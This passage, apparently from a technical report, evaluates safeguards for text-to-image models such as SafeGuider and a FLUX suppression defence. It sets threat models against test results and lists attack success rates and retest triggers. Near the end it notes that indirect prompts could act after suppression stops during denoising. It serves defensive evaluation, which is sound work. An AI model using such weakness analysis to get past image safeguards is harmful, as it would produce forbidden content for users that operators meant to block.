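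The quality limit allows the loss of one picture in twenty, which someone who generates several and keeps the best can tolerate. If the losses were much higher, artists who draw people would probably go back to an older model without suppression. The delay limit is zero because suppression in the weights need not slow the model down. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.8 seconds per image on undefended FLUX and 5.8 or 5.9 seconds after three of the four weight-editing methods they tried.

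### Events that require a new test

| Event | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| New image model | Repeat every line | Repeat every line before release |
| New text encoder | Retrain any filter that reads embeddings; repeat the text attacks and the false positive tests | Repeat the suppression tests, including with the old encoder put back |
| New attack family | Run an adaptive search with it against every safeguard | Test it and publish the result; existing copies stay as they are |
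| New input channel | Test it alone and together with text | Test add-ons that let the model accept other inputs |

These events are frequent. OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and Images 2.6 eight weeks later, on 4 November. According to OpenAI's system card, the first added sketches, templates and shared prompts. The second added animated GIFs. A new output such as animation matters as much as a new input, because a filter that inspects one frame could miss a forbidden image in another.

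Rerunning an old test set is a useful start. OpenAI gave the same adversarial prompts to Images 2.0 and both 2.5 models. An unsafe image reached the user for 1.64% of the prompts with Images 2.0, and for 1.09% and 1.41% with the 2.5 models. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the test gives no strong evidence of improvement or decline.

Some changes come from outside the company. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a developer who keeps estimating the risk after launch, for instance by paying people to report successful attacks, and improves the safeguards if the estimate becomes unacceptable. The hosted operator could do this and repair the service the same day. The publisher could do the same, but a repair would reach only people who chose to download the new version.

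### SafeGuider's statement against the same lines

SafeGuider's threat model combines the two columns, because its adversary can read the weights but its governor works only on a hosted service. The table below compares what SafeGuider states with what it tested.

| Line | Threat model | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden images and judge | Open | Seven categories; two classifiers as judges, with no reported human check |
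| Access to the weights | Fixed: full | One gradient-based search, aimed at the prompt's embedding |
| Knowledge of the defences | Fixed: full | Used only in the adaptive test |
| Feedback and attempts | Open | No success rate by number of attempts |
| Input channels | Text, by implication | Text |
| What the adversary cannot do | Open | Direct changes to the embedding set aside |
| Place of the governor | Fixed: no direct access to the parameters | Needs a text encoder |
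| Maximum success rate | Open | Recogniser misses 0.01% to 5.48%, without intervals |
| Limits on harm to ordinary users | High quality, with no figure | 0.15% and 0.70% false positives; 11.87 seconds added on average |
| Response to an unsafe prompt | Fixed: safe completion | Amount of harmful content removed |
| Adaptive test | None specified | Sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4; at most 1.84% |
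| Events that require a new test | Open | Two other models, without an adaptive attack |

The largest gap is that the statement assumes an attacker with full knowledge, while the adaptive test was narrow. The statement also promises robustness to out-of-distribution attacks, but the team tested only two families. It names three image models, and for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1 the team reports the recogniser's misses and some example pictures, not how much harmful content the full system removed.

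Safe completion has a similar gap. For themes other than sex, Qi and colleagues report that the full system removed 93% to 96% of the harmful content. Like the nudity figures, these are removal rates, not success rates, and they depend on Q16, a weak judge.

SafeGuider would meet some of the hosted service's limits. According to the team's results table, its recogniser is fast enough, and its false positive rate is low enough on COCO captions but not on the other datasets. It would probably fail the 2% limit on attack success, because even the unadapted prompts that Jing and colleagues used produced unsafe images far more often than that.

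### The 2026 statement by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues say less about their adversary, and their threat model fits the hosted column better. They specify what the adversary cannot do but set no limits on attempts, success or false alarms. They tested on FLUX.1-dev, which anyone can download, but they assume the adversary cannot change the parameters or the defence, so the results apply only where someone other than the adversary runs the model.

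The team ran no adaptive test. Their stated threat model does not specify that the adversary knows about the defence, so the omission contradicts it less than the same omission would contradict SafeGuider's. The adversarial prompts they tested came from four fixed sets, all with sexual content.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Risk remaining with the defence | Risk remaining with a keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
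| I2P | 931 | 40.9% | 97.1% |
| MMA | 1,000 | 28.3% | 100.0% |
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 59.1% | 96.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 80 | 69.2% | 32.2% |

With this much risk left, the method could hardly meet the 2% limit alone, although these figures are not attack success rates. Raising the suppression strength sixfold cut the remaining risk on the team's explicit prompts only from 45.9% to 29.7%, and it made harmless pictures worse. The keyword filter was nearly useless on three of the prompt sets but did much better than the defence on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts often name the forbidden concept. A hosted service could run both the filter and the defence cheaply.

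Three people also rated how sexual the pictures looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. The defence lowered the average from 3.70 to 2.39 and barely changed their ratings of quality on harmless prompts (4.53 and 4.55). These ratings are better evidence of what users would see than a count of body parts, but an average can't show how many pictures still broke the policy. The defence also adds 2.4 seconds per image, more than twice the hosted service's limit.

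An adaptive test should examine when the defence acts. The defence suppresses risky words only in the earlier part of denoising, on the grounds that the later steps mainly refine detail. Huang and colleagues found that, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the forbidden meaning of visual synonyms emerged only in the later steps. If FLUX behaves the same way, some indirect prompts could take effect after the suppression stops.
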